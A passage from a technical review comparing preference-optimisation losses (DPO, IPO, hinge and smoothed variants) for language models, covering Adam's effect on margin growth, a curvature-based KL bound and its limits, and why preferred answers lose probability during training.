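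In *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) proved that, in the linear case, the logistic loss under Adam falls at least exponentially in the sum of the learning rates so far. The margin therefore grows in proportion to that sum, whereas under gradient descent it grows only in proportion to the sum's logarithm.

How much this matters can be calculated for Azar and colleagues' two-answer example, with their learning rate of 0.01 and 18,000 steps, and with Adam's usual averaging constants:

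| Beta | Margin with gradient descent (nats) | Margin with Adam (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | a little over 100 |
| 1 | 6 | about 15 |

At beta = 0.1, gradient descent would need more than 100 million steps to reach 100 nats. In a finite run, both optimisers move the model less far when beta is large. This helps explain why beta affected the KL divergence in the Pythia runs even though it does not affect the endpoint of the logistic loss.

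Adam's running average of squared gradients limits how fast the margin can grow. At the usual setting, the average keeps 99.9% of its value from one step to the next, so the divisor can shrink by at most 0.05% per step. In the example, the margin settles into steady growth of about 5 nats per thousand steps at beta = 0.1. The logistic T5 runs averaged 3.7 nats per thousand steps. The similarity may be a coincidence, since a network trained on mixed batches is very different from this example, but it shows that a margin of 73 nats doesn't require an unusual cause.

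Adam also adds a small constant, epsilon, to the divisor. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, show that Adam keeps rescaling the gradients until they are about as small as epsilon, then behaves like gradient descent. By then the size of the weights is of order log(1/epsilon), which is about 18 for the default epsilon of 10⁻⁸. In the final T5 batch, beta times the average margin was 7.3, so a typical pair was probably still well short of that transition.

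These theorems cover linear models trained on the whole dataset at every step. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) shows that Adam with one example per step can converge to a different solution from full-batch Adam. No study discussed here has trained the same policy on a preference loss with both Adam and plain gradient descent to see whether the collapse depends on the optimiser. The claim that Adam sustains the harmful growth in real preference training is therefore an inference.

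### Could the optimiser cause a sudden failure?

Sustained growth would explain why damage continues, but not a sudden collapse. Adam can fail abruptly, however. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) describes runs in which the loss falls steadily and then jumps much higher, even on a simple quadratic with a small learning rate. As the gradients shrink, so does the divisor in Adam's update, and the effective step grows until it is too large for the curvature of the loss.

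This mechanism does not explain the T5 results well. On well-fitted pairs, the logistic loss's curvature shrinks along with its slope, which offsets the larger effective step. The squared loss keeps its full curvature while its gradients shrink near the target, so under this mechanism it should be less stable than the logistic loss, but the squared-loss runs were the stable ones.

A related failure begins with an unusually large gradient. *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models* (2023) found that the running average sometimes lagged behind a change in the training signal and underestimated the new gradients, which made the updates too large. The paper credits Noam Shazeer and Mitchell Stern, who designed Adafactor, with first noticing the problem. With Adam's usual constants, one gradient far above the recent level can move a parameter, over the steps that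 follow, about as far as thirty ordinary steps would.

A long logistic run might well produce such gradients. Suppose that 31 pairs in a batch of 32 have the final T5 margin of 73.2 nats, and that the last pair is mislabelled and has a margin of −20. At beta = 0.1, the slope of the mislabelled pair is 0.88, while the slopes of the other 31 add up to 0.02. The mislabelled pair supplies nearly all of the update, and Adam can turn even a weak signal from it into a full-sized step. Pairs of nearly identical answers are another likely source of such gradients, because a network can separate them only by drastically changing the probabilities of a few tokens.

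Xu and colleagues report an average DPO margin of 1,540 nats on Qwen3-8B, which also suggests that unfitted pairs play a role. At any beta above 0.02, the slope of the logistic loss at that margin is less than one ten-trillionth. Pairs at such margins add almost nothing to the gradient, so their margins probably grew that large through updates for less well-fitted pairs, which change the same parameters.

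Two observations limit this explanation. The training loss in the T5 runs fell steadily, whereas oversized steps would normally cause spikes. Hard pairs also produce large gradients under the squared loss, whose slope is −6 at a margin of −20 and zero at the target margin. The gradient being concentrated on a few pairs therefore cannot by itself distinguish the two losses. They differ in how the fitted pairs respond when such an update disturbs them, which depends on curvature.

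### A finite target or a squared shape?

Azar and colleagues' argument concerns the squared loss's finite target, not its ever-growing slope. One can give the logistic loss such a target without changing its basic shape.

The simplest method is label smoothing, which treats each recorded choice as slightly doubtful. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) attributes this version of DPO to Eric Mitchell, who called it conservative DPO. *Would I Lie To You?* (2024) gives its loss as a weighted average, with weight 1 − s on the ordinary loss and weight s on the loss with the two answers swapped, where s is the assumed chance that a label is wrong. This is the average logistic loss for raters who disagree, with p = 1 − s, so the target margin is finite. At beta = 0.1 and s = 0.1, it is 22 nats. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), which uses the method as a baseline, describes it as training to "a fixed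 delta from the reference model".

In *C-3DPO*, Asadi, Han and colleagues (2025) show that the squared loss also fits this description. They treat preference training as classification, where the prediction is the policy's implied win probability. DPO uses the ordinary classification loss with a label of 1, while IPO uses a squared error on the log-odds with a soft label of 1/(1 + exp(−1/2)), about 0.62. They conclude that IPO avoids the vanishing KL control "merely because it employs soft classification labels", and that smoothed DPO would avoid it equally well.

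The figure of 0.62 assumes Azar and colleagues' notation, in which the target is 1/(2 tau). If the squared loss is instead written as (beta z − 1)², a smoothed logistic loss with the same beta has the same target when its label is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, which corresponds to s = 0.27.

Once their targets match, the losses still differ in shape. The table gives the slopes of four losses at beta = 0.1, each divided by the absolute value of its slope at zero margin. Training widens the margin where the slope is negative and narrows it where the slope is positive.

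| Margin (nats) | Logistic | Hinge | Smoothed logistic, s = 0.27 | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 5 | −0.76 | −1 | −0.47 | −0.5 |
| 20 | −0.24 | 0 | +0.65 | +1 |
| 73.2 | −0.0013 | 0 | +1.16 | +6.3 |

The smoothed and squared losses are nearly the same up to the target margin. Beyond it, both pull the margin back, but the pull levels off with the smoothed loss and grows without limit with the squared loss. The hinge loss stops pushing the margin up at the target and never pulls it back. Long training runs with each of the four losses (logistic, smoothed, squared and hinge) at the same beta would help considerably to isolate what protects a model.

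None of the studies discussed here has done this or tracked answer quality over many epochs for both IPO and smoothed DPO. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) presents smoothed DPO, IPO and a smoothed version of IPO as ways to handle uncertain labels. The other papers also use smoothing mainly to handle noise, which may be why nobody has tested whether it prevents late collapse.

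The closest experiment used another logistic loss with a finite target. Fisch and colleagues added a penalty to DPO that keeps probability on answers the reference model would produce, and called the result pessimistic DPO. In a simplified analysis, it has the same best margin for a single pair as a suitably scaled squared loss. They trained it alongside DPO and IPO on 30,000 TL;DR comparisons for 10,000 steps of 16 pairs, or just over five epochs. That would be long enough for a collapse to appear, but they used a validation set to choose which model to report, which can hide any decline after the peak.

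They also find that the squared loss, because of its shape, can reduce a preference margin when given more evidence for that preference. Suppose a beats b and b beats c in the data. With a target of 10 nats for each pair, the squared loss places a 20 nats above c. Adding the comparison "a beats c" reduces that margin to 13.3 nats, because the new pair also has a target of only 10. In small simulations, the same addition made no visible difference to pessimistic DPO, whose slope does not keep growing with distance from the target.

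Existing runs with the hinge loss are the best evidence on whether a finite target is enough. In Rafailov and colleagues' Pythia experiments, the hinge loss still produced the rise and fall in quality despite its finite target, and it was more prone to decline than the squared loss at the same beta. Even after a loss stops acting on a pair, that pair's margin can drift as the network learns from other pairs. These declines were gradual and occurred within one epoch, so they do not settle what causes the later collapse, but they count against the simple version of Azar and colleagues' explanation, in which the logistic loss lacks only a finite target.

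## Does the flatness of the logistic loss explain the collapse?

The models that Rafailov and colleagues trained with the hinge loss collapsed even though that loss has a finite target. The hinge loss has no curvature on either side of its target, whereas the squared loss is equally curved everywhere. Agarwal and colleagues use curvature to explain their results, writing in a summary for lay readers that the squared loss outperforms the logistic one "because it has better curvature properties".

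A policy with nearly the lowest possible loss must have nearly the right margins if the loss is strongly curved around its minimum, but its margins can be far off if the loss is flat. At beta = 0.1, the logistic loss falls by only 0.0007 as the margin grows from 73.2 nats to infinity.

Agarwal and colleagues formalise this idea in a theorem that gives an upper bound on the KL divergence between the trained policy and an ideal one. With values from their summarisation runs, the bound is far higher for the logistic loss than for the squared loss. But on a logarithmic scale, curvature accounts for only about a tenth of that difference, and the size of the margins accounts for the rest.

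### What the theorem assumes

The benchmark is the ideal policy, whose margin on every pair minimises the average loss over that pair's labels. With the logistic loss, Bradley-Terry preferences and the reference model as the base policy, it is the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective. A more ambitious benchmark would be a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, but earlier work showed that minimising a loss of this kind does not generally produce such a policy.

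The theorem needs five assumptions:

- No policy under consideration gives any answer a log-probability below −R/4, and neither does the base policy. Every margin then lies between −R and R.
- One of these policies is the benchmark, so a single policy has the best margin on every possible pair at once. Statisticians call this realisability.
- The loss is proper, which means that the best margin for a pair depends only on the share of labels that favour each answer.
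- The data cover the benchmark's answers, up to a constant C.
- The average loss is curved around the benchmark, with strength at least c. A mean squared margin error of m then adds at least cm/2 to the loss.

To state the coverage assumption, let the error Δ be the trained policy's log-probability for an answer minus the benchmark's, after subtracting from each its average over the dataset's answers to that prompt. This subtraction removes a per-prompt constant that does not affect the losses. The assumption is that the mean of Δ² over the benchmark's answers is at most C times its mean over the dataset's answers. This holds if the benchmark never gives an answer more than C times as often as it appears in the dataset. It can also hold with far less data if the log-probabilities depend on a limited set of features, because the data then need to cover only those features.

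C can differ between the losses because each has its own benchmark. When raters mostly agree, the best margins are much larger for the logistic loss than for the squared loss. The logistic benchmark therefore tends to lie further from the data, which would make C larger for the logistic loss.

### From a small loss to a small divergence

If the trained policy's average loss exceeds the benchmark's by at most ε, the mean squared margin error is at most 2ε/c, where c is the curvature. This is because the average slope is zero at the benchmark, so only curvature contributes to the excess. The squared loss has curvature 2, so for ε = 0.01 the typical error in beta z is at most 0.1, or 1 nat at beta = 0.1. With the logistic curvature at 73.2 nats, the same excess loss allows a typical error of 55 nats.

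The margin error on a pair is the difference between the Δ values of its two answers. If the answers are independent draws, the mean of Δ² over the data is half the mean squared margin error, and is therefore at most ε/c. By the coverage assumption, the mean of Δ² over the benchmark's answers is at most Cε/c.

The last step converts this into a divergence between distributions. With both averages taken over the benchmark's answers, the KL divergence is exactly

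KL(benchmark, trained policy) = log(average of exp(Δ)) − average of Δ

The exponential comes from the requirement that probabilities sum to one. If a policy overrates one answer, it must take probability from all the others, and a rare answer can end up with nearly all of it. Suppose the benchmark gives a bad answer a probability of one in a million, and the trained policy overrates it by 20 nats but gets all other scores right. The mean of Δ² over the benchmark's answers is only 0.0004, but the trained policy produces the bad answer 99.8% of the time, and the KL divergence is 6.2 nats.

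To cover such cases, Agarwal and colleagues use the inequality exp(Δ) ≤ 1 + Δ + (e^R/2)Δ², which holds whenever Δ is at most R. Their theorem is

average KL ≤ √(ε/c) + √(Cε/c) + (e^R/2) × (Cε/c)

As printed, the first square root lacks the factor C that appears in the lemma it comes from. This does not matter much, because both square roots can be avoided. Substituting the inequality into the exact formula for the KL divergence cancels the averages of Δ and leaves only the last term.

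### The measured values

Agarwal and colleagues estimate R by the average margin in the last training batch, and c by the curvature of the loss at that margin. For the two runs that used the starting model as the base policy, the last term of the bound comes to:

| | Logistic loss | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|
| R (nats) | 73.2 | 4.68 |
| c | 0.00066 | 2.0 |
| e^R/2 | 3 × 10³¹ | 54 |
| Last term, as a multiple of Cε | 5 × 10³⁴ | 27 |

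The two coefficients differ by a factor of about 10³³. The difference in R accounts for about 30 of these 33 orders of magnitude, and the difference in curvature for about three and a half. With the curvature of the squared loss, the logistic run would still have had a coefficient over 10³¹. If it had stopped at 4.68 nats, its coefficient would have been about 230.

The general pattern follows from the logistic curvature, which is close to e^(−beta R) at large margins. Dividing by it makes the last term grow as e^((1 + beta)R), compared with e^R for the squared loss. At beta = 0.1, the curvature therefore accounts for one eleventh of the exponent.

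The bound is vacuous for the logistic run. If no answer has a log-probability below −R/4, the KL divergence cannot exceed R/4 whatever the loss, which is 18.3 nats here. The bound's last term is smaller than that only if Cε is less than about 4 × 10⁻³⁴. Agarwal and colleagues note that the excess loss typically shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of comparisons. Even if every other constant were 1, making Cε that small would take more than 10⁶⁶ comparisons.

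The squared bound is also useful only when the excess loss is small. The theorem improves on the trivial limit of 1.17 nats only if Cε is below about 0.04. With C = 10, the excess loss ε would have to be below 0.004, for a loss that starts at 1.

The values of c need a correction that makes little difference. The theorem requires c and R to refer to the same quantity, but R is in nats of z, while the logistic value of 0.00066 is the curvature in beta z at beta = 0.1. Converted to z, the logistic curvature is 0.0000066. The squared loss's curvature changes from 2.0 to 0.02 at beta = 0.1, or to 0.5 at beta = 0.5. If both runs used beta = 0.1, the ratio between the two curvatures stays the same. If the squared run used 0.5, curvature contributes nearly five of the about 35 orders of magnitude.

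The paper also gives inconsistent constants for the squared loss, 1/2 in the text and 2.0 in the table of measurements. The proof multiplies the squared error by c/2, so 2 is the right value for a derivative with respect to beta z.

A more serious problem is that R should be a maximum over all possible answers, which can be far larger than an average over one batch. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows so many 20-token answers that at least one must have a log-probability below −207. R is then at least 830 nats, and e^R is about 10³⁶⁰ for either loss. A weaker condition would be enough for the proof, which only needs a limit on how much the trained policy overrates any answer that the benchmark might give. But Agarwal and colleagues did not measure this overrating, and it cannot be determined from margins on training pairs.

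*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that DPO and IPO both need global coverage, which roughly means that the data must represent the answers of every policy that training could produce, including bad ones. Without such coverage or a limit on log-probabilities, even an exact minimiser of the IPO loss can have a value of minus infinity on the KL-penalised objective, because it gives answers that the reference model never would. The better curvature of IPO's squared loss therefore does not remove the problem. Theorem 3.6 needs coverage only of the benchmark's answers, but it excludes this failure by assuming a finite R, which introduces the factor e^R.

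### Cause and effect

Agarwal and colleagues describe the much worse bound for the logistic runs as empirical confirmation of their theory. But an upper bound on the divergence only limits how bad the policy could be, and a policy can be excellent even when its bound is useless. Such exponential factors are common in the theory of logistic models, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge in the published version of their paper. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) calls a similar factor, for the curvature of the Bradley-Terry model, a "crude bound".

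The theorem also covers every policy with a small enough excess loss, however training arrived at it, so it cannot explain why the T5 summaries improved for 2,000 steps before they got worse. Letting c shrink as the margin grows would not account for this time course on fitted pairs with unanimous labels, because the remaining logistic loss shrinks just as fast. At a margin of 73.2 nats both are about 0.00066, and at larger margins both are close to exp(−beta z). The ratio ε/c on such pairs therefore stays near 1, and only e^R gets worse. Pairs outside the training set could behave differently, because a policy that ranks some of them wrongly by a wide margin has a large excess loss.

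R may be a symptom of the collapse rather than its cause. Agarwal and colleagues measured it at the end of the run, long after the summaries had deteriorated. Whatever lowered the log-probabilities of both chosen and rejected summaries could have both widened the margin and degraded the summaries. They suspect that the fall in log-probabilities caused the collapse, which is a different explanation from curvature.

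Training with a squared loss with a target of 73 nats, which requires a beta of about 0.014, would help to show whether the flatness of the logistic loss or the large margins caused the collapse. At that margin, the squared loss would still be more than 50 times as curved in z as the logistic loss at beta = 0.1. If the summaries collapsed anyway, large margins would be the more likely cause. The nearest evidence is from Shi and colleagues, whose IPO runs declined when the gaps between chosen and rejected answers were very large. This favours the large margins as the cause, although those declines were less dramatic than the T5 collapse.

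The hinge runs declined more, which is some evidence for the curvature explanation. However, they also moved further from the reference model than the squared runs at the same beta, so this comparison has the same confound.

The reverse experiment would add curvature to the logistic loss. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) distinguishes two ways to guarantee curvature. The first is to assume that training stays in a bounded region, where the logistic loss always has some curvature. The second is to add a quadratic penalty on the parameters, which supplies curvature everywhere. The penalty would also hold the margins down, so a stable run would not show whether the added curvature or the smaller margins had helped.

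The logistic loss has little disadvantage in a small enough region. While beta z stays between −1 and 1, the curvature of the logistic loss is at least 0.197. When both losses are rescaled to have the same initial slope, the squared loss is at most about 2.5 times as curved in that range.

Some researchers regard a flat tail as an advantage. *A Principled Loss Function for Direct Language Model Alignment* (2025) proposes a loss whose gradient vanishes once the model has learned a pair, and argues that this makes training stable. The paper attributes DPO's instability to a gradient that explodes as the rejected answer's probability approaches zero. But that gradient is taken with respect to the probability itself. A network changes the probability through its logarithm, so the chain rule multiplies the gradient by the same tiny probability. This cancels the explosion and leaves only the logistic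 slope, which fades. The proposal still points to something that Theorem 3.6 leaves out, which is that a flat loss allows large errors but also pushes the model less towards them. Which effect is stronger depends on the optimiser and on the other pairs in the batch.

The source of the answers may matter more than the shape of the loss. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* compares offline DPO with a version that repeatedly collects comparisons of the current policy's answers. To reach a parameter error of δ, the offline version needs an extra factor of 1/δ² in data, while the on-policy version needs only a factor of ln(1/δ) in the number of rounds. For an error of 0.01, these factors are 10,000 and 4.6. Both versions use the logistic loss, so better coverage produces this gain without a change in curvature.

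### The cost of a linear preference model

Realisability is harder to satisfy with the squared loss, because it requires the less realistic linear model of preferences mentioned earlier:

P(a beats b) = 1/2 + (r(a) − r(b))/2

In an appendix, Agarwal and colleagues relax the assumption and let the benchmark's loss exceed the best possible loss on each pair by some amount ε′. The bound then contains ε + 2ε′ instead of ε.

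The earlier example with three answers, in which the best squared margins do not add up, indicates the rough size of ε′. At the compromise, the average loss on each pair is about 0.043 above that pair's minimum. Twice this is 0.087, which is about double the value at which the measured squared bound stops being informative, even with C = 1 and no other error. More data would not reduce this error, because it comes from the preference model.

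The logistic loss has no such shortfall in this example because its benchmark is realisable, although its curvature is weaker. If real preferences violate the Bradley-Terry model, the logistic loss has a shortfall too. We therefore cannot use the theorem to rank the two losses without knowing how the preferences behave, how large the margins become and how well the data cover good answers.

### When log losses do better

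In offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns to act from a fixed record of past actions and their costs, theory and some experiments favour the log loss over the squared loss. A common method predicts the cost of each action, on a scale from 0 to 1, and chooses the action with the lowest prediction. The predictor can minimise either the squared loss or the log loss, −y log q − (1 − y) log(1 − q), where q is the prediction and y the observed cost.

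*The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Kallus and Sun, 2024) surveys the theory. In the worst case, the amount by which the learned policy's cost exceeds the best policy's shrinks as 1/√n with either loss, where n is the number of samples. If the best policy has almost no cost, the log loss improves the rate to 1/n, but the squared loss does not. Ignoring constants, at n = 10,000, 1/√n is 0.01 and 1/n is 0.0001.

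They prove the gap with an example they simplified from *Efficient First-Order Contextual Bandits* (2021), which first found the advantage. For n = 10,000, the example has a common situation in which action A almost always costs 0 and action B always costs 0.00125. In a rare situation, which comes up about once in the dataset, A costs 0 or 1 with equal probability and B always costs 0.5.

The learner must choose between a correct predictor and a wrong one. The wrong predictor puts the cost of A at 0.0025 in the common situation, which is too high and leads to choosing B, and at 0 in the rare one. In about 16% of datasets, the rare situation comes up exactly once and A never has any cost in either situation. The total losses on action A are then:

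| Loss | Correct predictor | Wrong predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Squared | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Log | 0.8 | 25 |

The squared loss selects the wrong predictor because a single noisy observation outweighs small errors on 9,999 low-noise ones. The resulting policy has about 20 times the cost of the best one. The log loss selects the correct predictor because it heavily penalizes even small errors when the observed costs are consistently zero.

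Ayoub, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this on control problems in *Switching the Loss Reduces the Cost in Batch Reinforcement Learning*. In one, an underpowered car has to reach the top of a hill, and the data consist of up to 30,000 attempts by a random policy. Training with the log loss produced a near-optimal policy from data with a single successful attempt. Training with the squared loss gave better results as the number of successes grew, but needed more data. The log loss also needed less data to learn to balance a pendulum. On two Atari games, the log loss did better than the squared loss on Seaquest and about the same on Asterix.

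These findings do not contradict the T5 experiment, because the loss applies to a different quantity. In reinforcement learning, it measures the error in a predicted cost between 0 and 1. On that scale, the average log loss has a curvature of 1/(q(1 − q)) at its minimum, which is at least 4 and grows without limit as q approaches 0 or 1, so it is more curved than the squared loss, which has a curvature of 2. As a function of the log-odds, or margin, its curvature is q(1 − q), which is at most 0.25 and approaches 0 at the same extremes, so it is flatter than the squared loss.

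A preference-trained policy depends on margins, which can change by many nats while the predicted win probability barely changes. This also limits what a small logistic loss can guarantee. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* connects this loss to how often the policy shifts the odds between two answers toward the one raters prefer, but does not treat that frequency as a complete measure of the quality of generated text.

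The two losses also have different targets in preference training, even with unlimited data. But in the reinforcement learning problems, both are minimized at the average cost, which *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves for the log loss. They therefore give the same result in those problems with enough data and a flexible enough predictor.

Finally, the reinforcement learning results rely on much better coverage than a preference dataset provides with its two answers per prompt. In the example with two actions, the learner sees the cost of both actions every time. Ayoub and colleagues assume that the data represent every situation and action that any policy could reach.

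## Why do preferred answers lose probability, and where does it go?

Agarwal and colleagues suspect that their logistic runs collapsed because the T5 model became less likely to write even the chosen summaries. Researchers call a fall in the probability of chosen answers likelihood displacement. Both losses allow it, and a moderate fall often accompanies better text, even though raters preferred the answers that became less likely.

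### What the comparisons leave open

In Azar and colleagues' example with three answers, both losses could reach their minimum while most of the probability went to an answer that no rater had seen. In their study of the Pythia models, Rafailov and colleagues express this freedom in linear algebra. A list holds the change in log-probability since training began for every possible answer to every prompt. Each comparison is a row with +1 for the chosen answer, −1 for the rejected one and 0 for all others, and multiplying this row by the list gives the margin. Stacked together, the rows form a matrix with far more columns (one per possible answer) than rows (one per comparison), so it has a large null space, the set of changes that leave every margin the same.

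Lowering the probabilities of both answers in a pair by the same factor and raising that of an unseen answer leaves the loss unchanged, so the loss has infinitely many minima that put probability on unseen answers. This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the loss, so it applies to the logistic, squared and hinge losses.

Their smallest example also has three answers to one prompt, but with one vote for the first over the second and one for the second over the first. The best margin between these two answers is zero. Probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) reach the minimum loss, and so do (0, 0, 1), at least as a limit. A single vote also leaves the probabilities undetermined, although Rafailov and colleagues suggest that conflicting votes are the cause. The conflict only makes the best margin finite for the logistic loss. Asadi and colleagues describe the same problem as having one equation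 for two unknown probabilities.

Rafailov and colleagues tested what training does with this freedom in a tree-shaped toy task. A small recurrent network chooses one of three actions at each of three steps, so 27 sequences are possible. They fine-tuned it on three demonstrations and then trained it on a single comparison between two of them, using DPO, IPO or SLiC with beta at 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5. With every loss, a few sequences outside the comparison gained much of the probability, and the finite target of IPO's squared loss did not prevent this. In one DPO run the chosen sequence kept a large share, but the results varied when that run was repeated, as expected if many endpoints fit the data equally well.

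### Why both answers fall together

The null space would also allow both answers to rise. The gradients decide which way they go, as Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, show. Let g be the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability with respect to the network's parameters, and h the gradient of the rejected answer's. After a small step of gradient descent on one pair, the log-probabilities change in proportion to

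chosen: |g|² − g·h

rejected: g·h − |h|²

The dot product g·h is positive when a change in the parameters that makes one answer more probable does the same for the other. Chen and colleagues find that this is typical. The chosen answer loses probability when g·h is larger than |g|², which can happen only if the rejected answer has the longer gradient. Suppose g has length 1, h has length 1.5 and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.8. The chosen answer then changes by −0.2 and the rejected one by −1.05, so the margin grows by 0.85 while both answers lose probability.

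The choice of loss changes only a factor that multiplies both lines. Below the target margin, DPO and IPO therefore push the chosen answer's probability in the same direction. Beyond the target, IPO's factor changes sign, so a step that would have lowered the chosen answer's probability raises it instead. In Chen and colleagues' runs on Pythia-2.8B, the probabilities of both answers often fell under DPO and under IPO.

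The logistic and squared losses can still differ greatly in how far they lower the chosen answer's log-probability. If the proportions in the example stayed fixed, the chosen answer would have lost 2.4 nats at a margin of 10 nats and 17 nats at a margin of 73. Real gradients change during training, but this is one way the same mechanism could produce both the mild fall in the squared-loss T5 runs and the sharp fall in the logistic-loss runs.

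### What makes the rejected gradient dominate?

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, argue that the rejected answer's gradient grows disproportionately large compared with the chosen answer's as training proceeds. When the gradients are taken with respect to the answers' probabilities, the ratio of the rejected gradient to the chosen one equals the chosen probability divided by the rejected probability. If the chosen answer is a thousand times as likely, the rejected gradient is a thousand times as large. Their formulas for IPO give the same ratio, so the imbalance does not depend on the loss being logistic.

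It is also much weaker in a real network. As with the exploding gradient in the previous section, working with log-probabilities cancels the ratio, and Yan and colleagues report in their appendix that the token-level gradients of the two answers are on the same scale. A smaller asymmetry remains because the gradient on a token's score (the number that the model converts into a probability) is proportional to one minus the token's probability. A chosen token at 95% has a factor of 0.05, and a rejected token at 5% has a factor of 0.95. Both losses share this asymmetry. The fading of the overall push is specific to the logistic loss, but it weakens the push on both answers equally.

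Similar answers make the dot product large. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) credits Razin and colleagues' *Unintentional Unalignment* with tracing displacement to the geometry of the model's internal representations. A language model summarises the text so far in a list of numbers, the hidden state, and uses it to score each possible next token. When two contexts have nearly the same hidden state, training on one also changes the predictions in the other.

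Suppose the chosen answer is "the cat sat" and the rejected one is "the dog sat". The model gives "sat" a probability of 90% after "the cat" and 60% after "the dog", and the two hidden states are almost equal. The chosen answer pushes the score of "sat" up by 0.1 units and the rejected answer pushes it down by 0.4, so "sat" becomes less likely in both contexts, even though both answers contain it. The loss again only multiplies both pushes by the same factor, so a squared loss has the same problem until the pair reaches its target.

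Ren and Sutherland's "squeezing effect", from *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, concerns where the probability goes. Lowering the log-probability of one token raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely token benefits most. The table shows one large step (step size 1) against a token that was already unlikely:

| Next token | Before | After |
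|---|---|---|
| Most likely token | 70% | 79% |
| Second token | 25% | 18% |
| Third token | 4% | 2.3% |
| Rejected token | 1% | 0.2% |

The rejected token lost less than one percentage point of probability, but the most likely token gained nine, mostly from the second most likely token. If that second token belongs to the chosen answer, the chosen answer loses probability. At the point where two answers first differ, the context is the same for both, and the push towards the chosen token exactly cancels this side effect. Squeezing therefore matters at later positions. Any loss that pushes down rejected answers can cause it, including the squared loss, though the squared loss does so for less time.

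Yan and colleagues expect the lost probability to disperse randomly over unseen answers. If squeezing is the cause, it should instead concentrate on answers that were already likely under the model. In the tree experiment, it concentrated on a few sequences, which fits squeezing better.

Im and colleagues propose a more general cause, the missing normalisation of the implicit reward. Because Z cancels, the DPO loss has no penalty for shifting probability from the two answers in a pair to other answers. The loss lacks this penalty rather than normalisation itself, since a language model's probabilities always sum to one. This is the null-space freedom again, and the squared loss has it too. It explains why displacement is possible, but the gradients are still needed to explain its direction.

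### When the fall accompanies improvement

Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen answers before preference training. If those answers resemble samples from the reference model, the average of log(policy/reference) over them is approximately

−KL(reference model, policy)

A KL divergence is never negative, so this average can only fall as the policy moves away, and some displacement is unavoidable if the policy is to learn anything. Rafailov and colleagues plotted the win rates of their Pythia models against the square root of this divergence, measured on held-out chosen answers. For DPO, IPO and SLiC, win rates first rose as the chosen answers lost probability and fell only after a certain point.

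Yan and colleagues got a more surprising result when they trained Baichuan2 models with DPO on mathematics problems, using four combinations of on-policy and off-policy answers. For the on-policy answers, the family's 33-billion-parameter model wrote eight solutions per problem, and GPT-4 picked the best and the worst. Off-policy chosen answers were the dataset's own solutions, and off-policy rejected answers came from an older Qwen model. The table gives the results for the 13-billion-parameter model, which trained on the same pairs. Changes are in nats per token, and scores are the percentage of fully correct solutions on two test sets.

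| Chosen answers | Rejected answers | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | MATH | SuperCLUE-Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | | | | 6.0 | 46.3 |
| Baichuan2 | Baichuan2 | −0.05 | −0.06 | 7.9 | 52.8 |
| Dataset | Baichuan2 | +0.05 | −0.31 | 4.8 | 47.9 |
| Baichuan2 | Qwen | +0.07 | −0.17 | 4.3 | 41.2 |
| Dataset | Qwen | +0.09 | −0.12 | 3.2 | 39.5 |

The chosen answers lost probability only when both answers were on-policy, and the model trained on those pairs scored best. Over a 200-token solution, 0.05 nats per token adds up to 10 nats. The 33-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern, although its chosen answers lost only 0.003 nats per token. A rise in chosen log-probability is therefore a poor sign of quality, but these results don't show that a fall helps, because the data sources differ in more than displacement.

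Yan and colleagues attribute the advantage of on-policy pairs to the rejected answers, which lost the least probability in that setting. In a toy version with 10 possible answers, they compared a starting probability of 12%, which imitates on-policy answers, with one of 2%. When the chosen and rejected answers both started at 12%, the best answer reached about 60% and little probability went to unseen answers. An unlikely rejected answer has little probability to lose, so lowering it further mostly moves probability among the other answers, as in the squeezing example.

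The choice of loss made almost no difference to scores on the real problems. With the 33-billion-parameter model, DPO scored 29.9% on MATH and 80.2% on SuperCLUE-Math, while IPO scored 30.0% and 80.5%. These runs lasted one epoch, and Yan and colleagues do not report log-probabilities for IPO.

Im and colleagues found one reason a large fall in an answer's probability can be harmless. They measured how much each token's log-probability changed after training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO. Most changes lay between −2.5 and +2.5 nats, but the largest fall in an answer was typically about 10 nats. A whole answer can therefore become 20,000 times less likely because a single word in it has become unlikely. The model may still write an equally good answer with a different word.

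### Do the remedies work for the right reason?

If displacement itself damages the text, directly supporting the chosen answers should help. Im and colleagues tested two ways of doing this. One adds the usual supervised fine-tuning loss on chosen answers to DPO. The other, DPOP, adds a penalty whenever a chosen answer falls below its reference probability. They compared both with their own N-DPO, which penalises any change in the combined probability of the two answers, whether up or down. All models trained for one epoch on UltraFeedback. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, a set of general instructions, corrected for answer length:

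| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18.2% | 18.8% | 4.5% |
| DPO | 23.7% | 21.7% | 9.0% |
| DPO with fine-tuning loss | 20.1% | 4.1% | 2.7% |
| DPOP | 18.2% | 15.9% | 4.4% |
| N-DPO | 25.5% | 25.0% | 9.9% |

Both methods meant to keep the chosen answers probable did worse than plain DPO on every model. The fine-tuning loss left Llama far below its starting point, probably because it trains the model to imitate UltraFeedback answers, which come from a mixture of other models. Chen and colleagues saw a related side effect with CPO, another loss that adds a likelihood term. The probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers sometimes rose together, so adding the term can replace an unwanted fall in probability with an unwanted rise.

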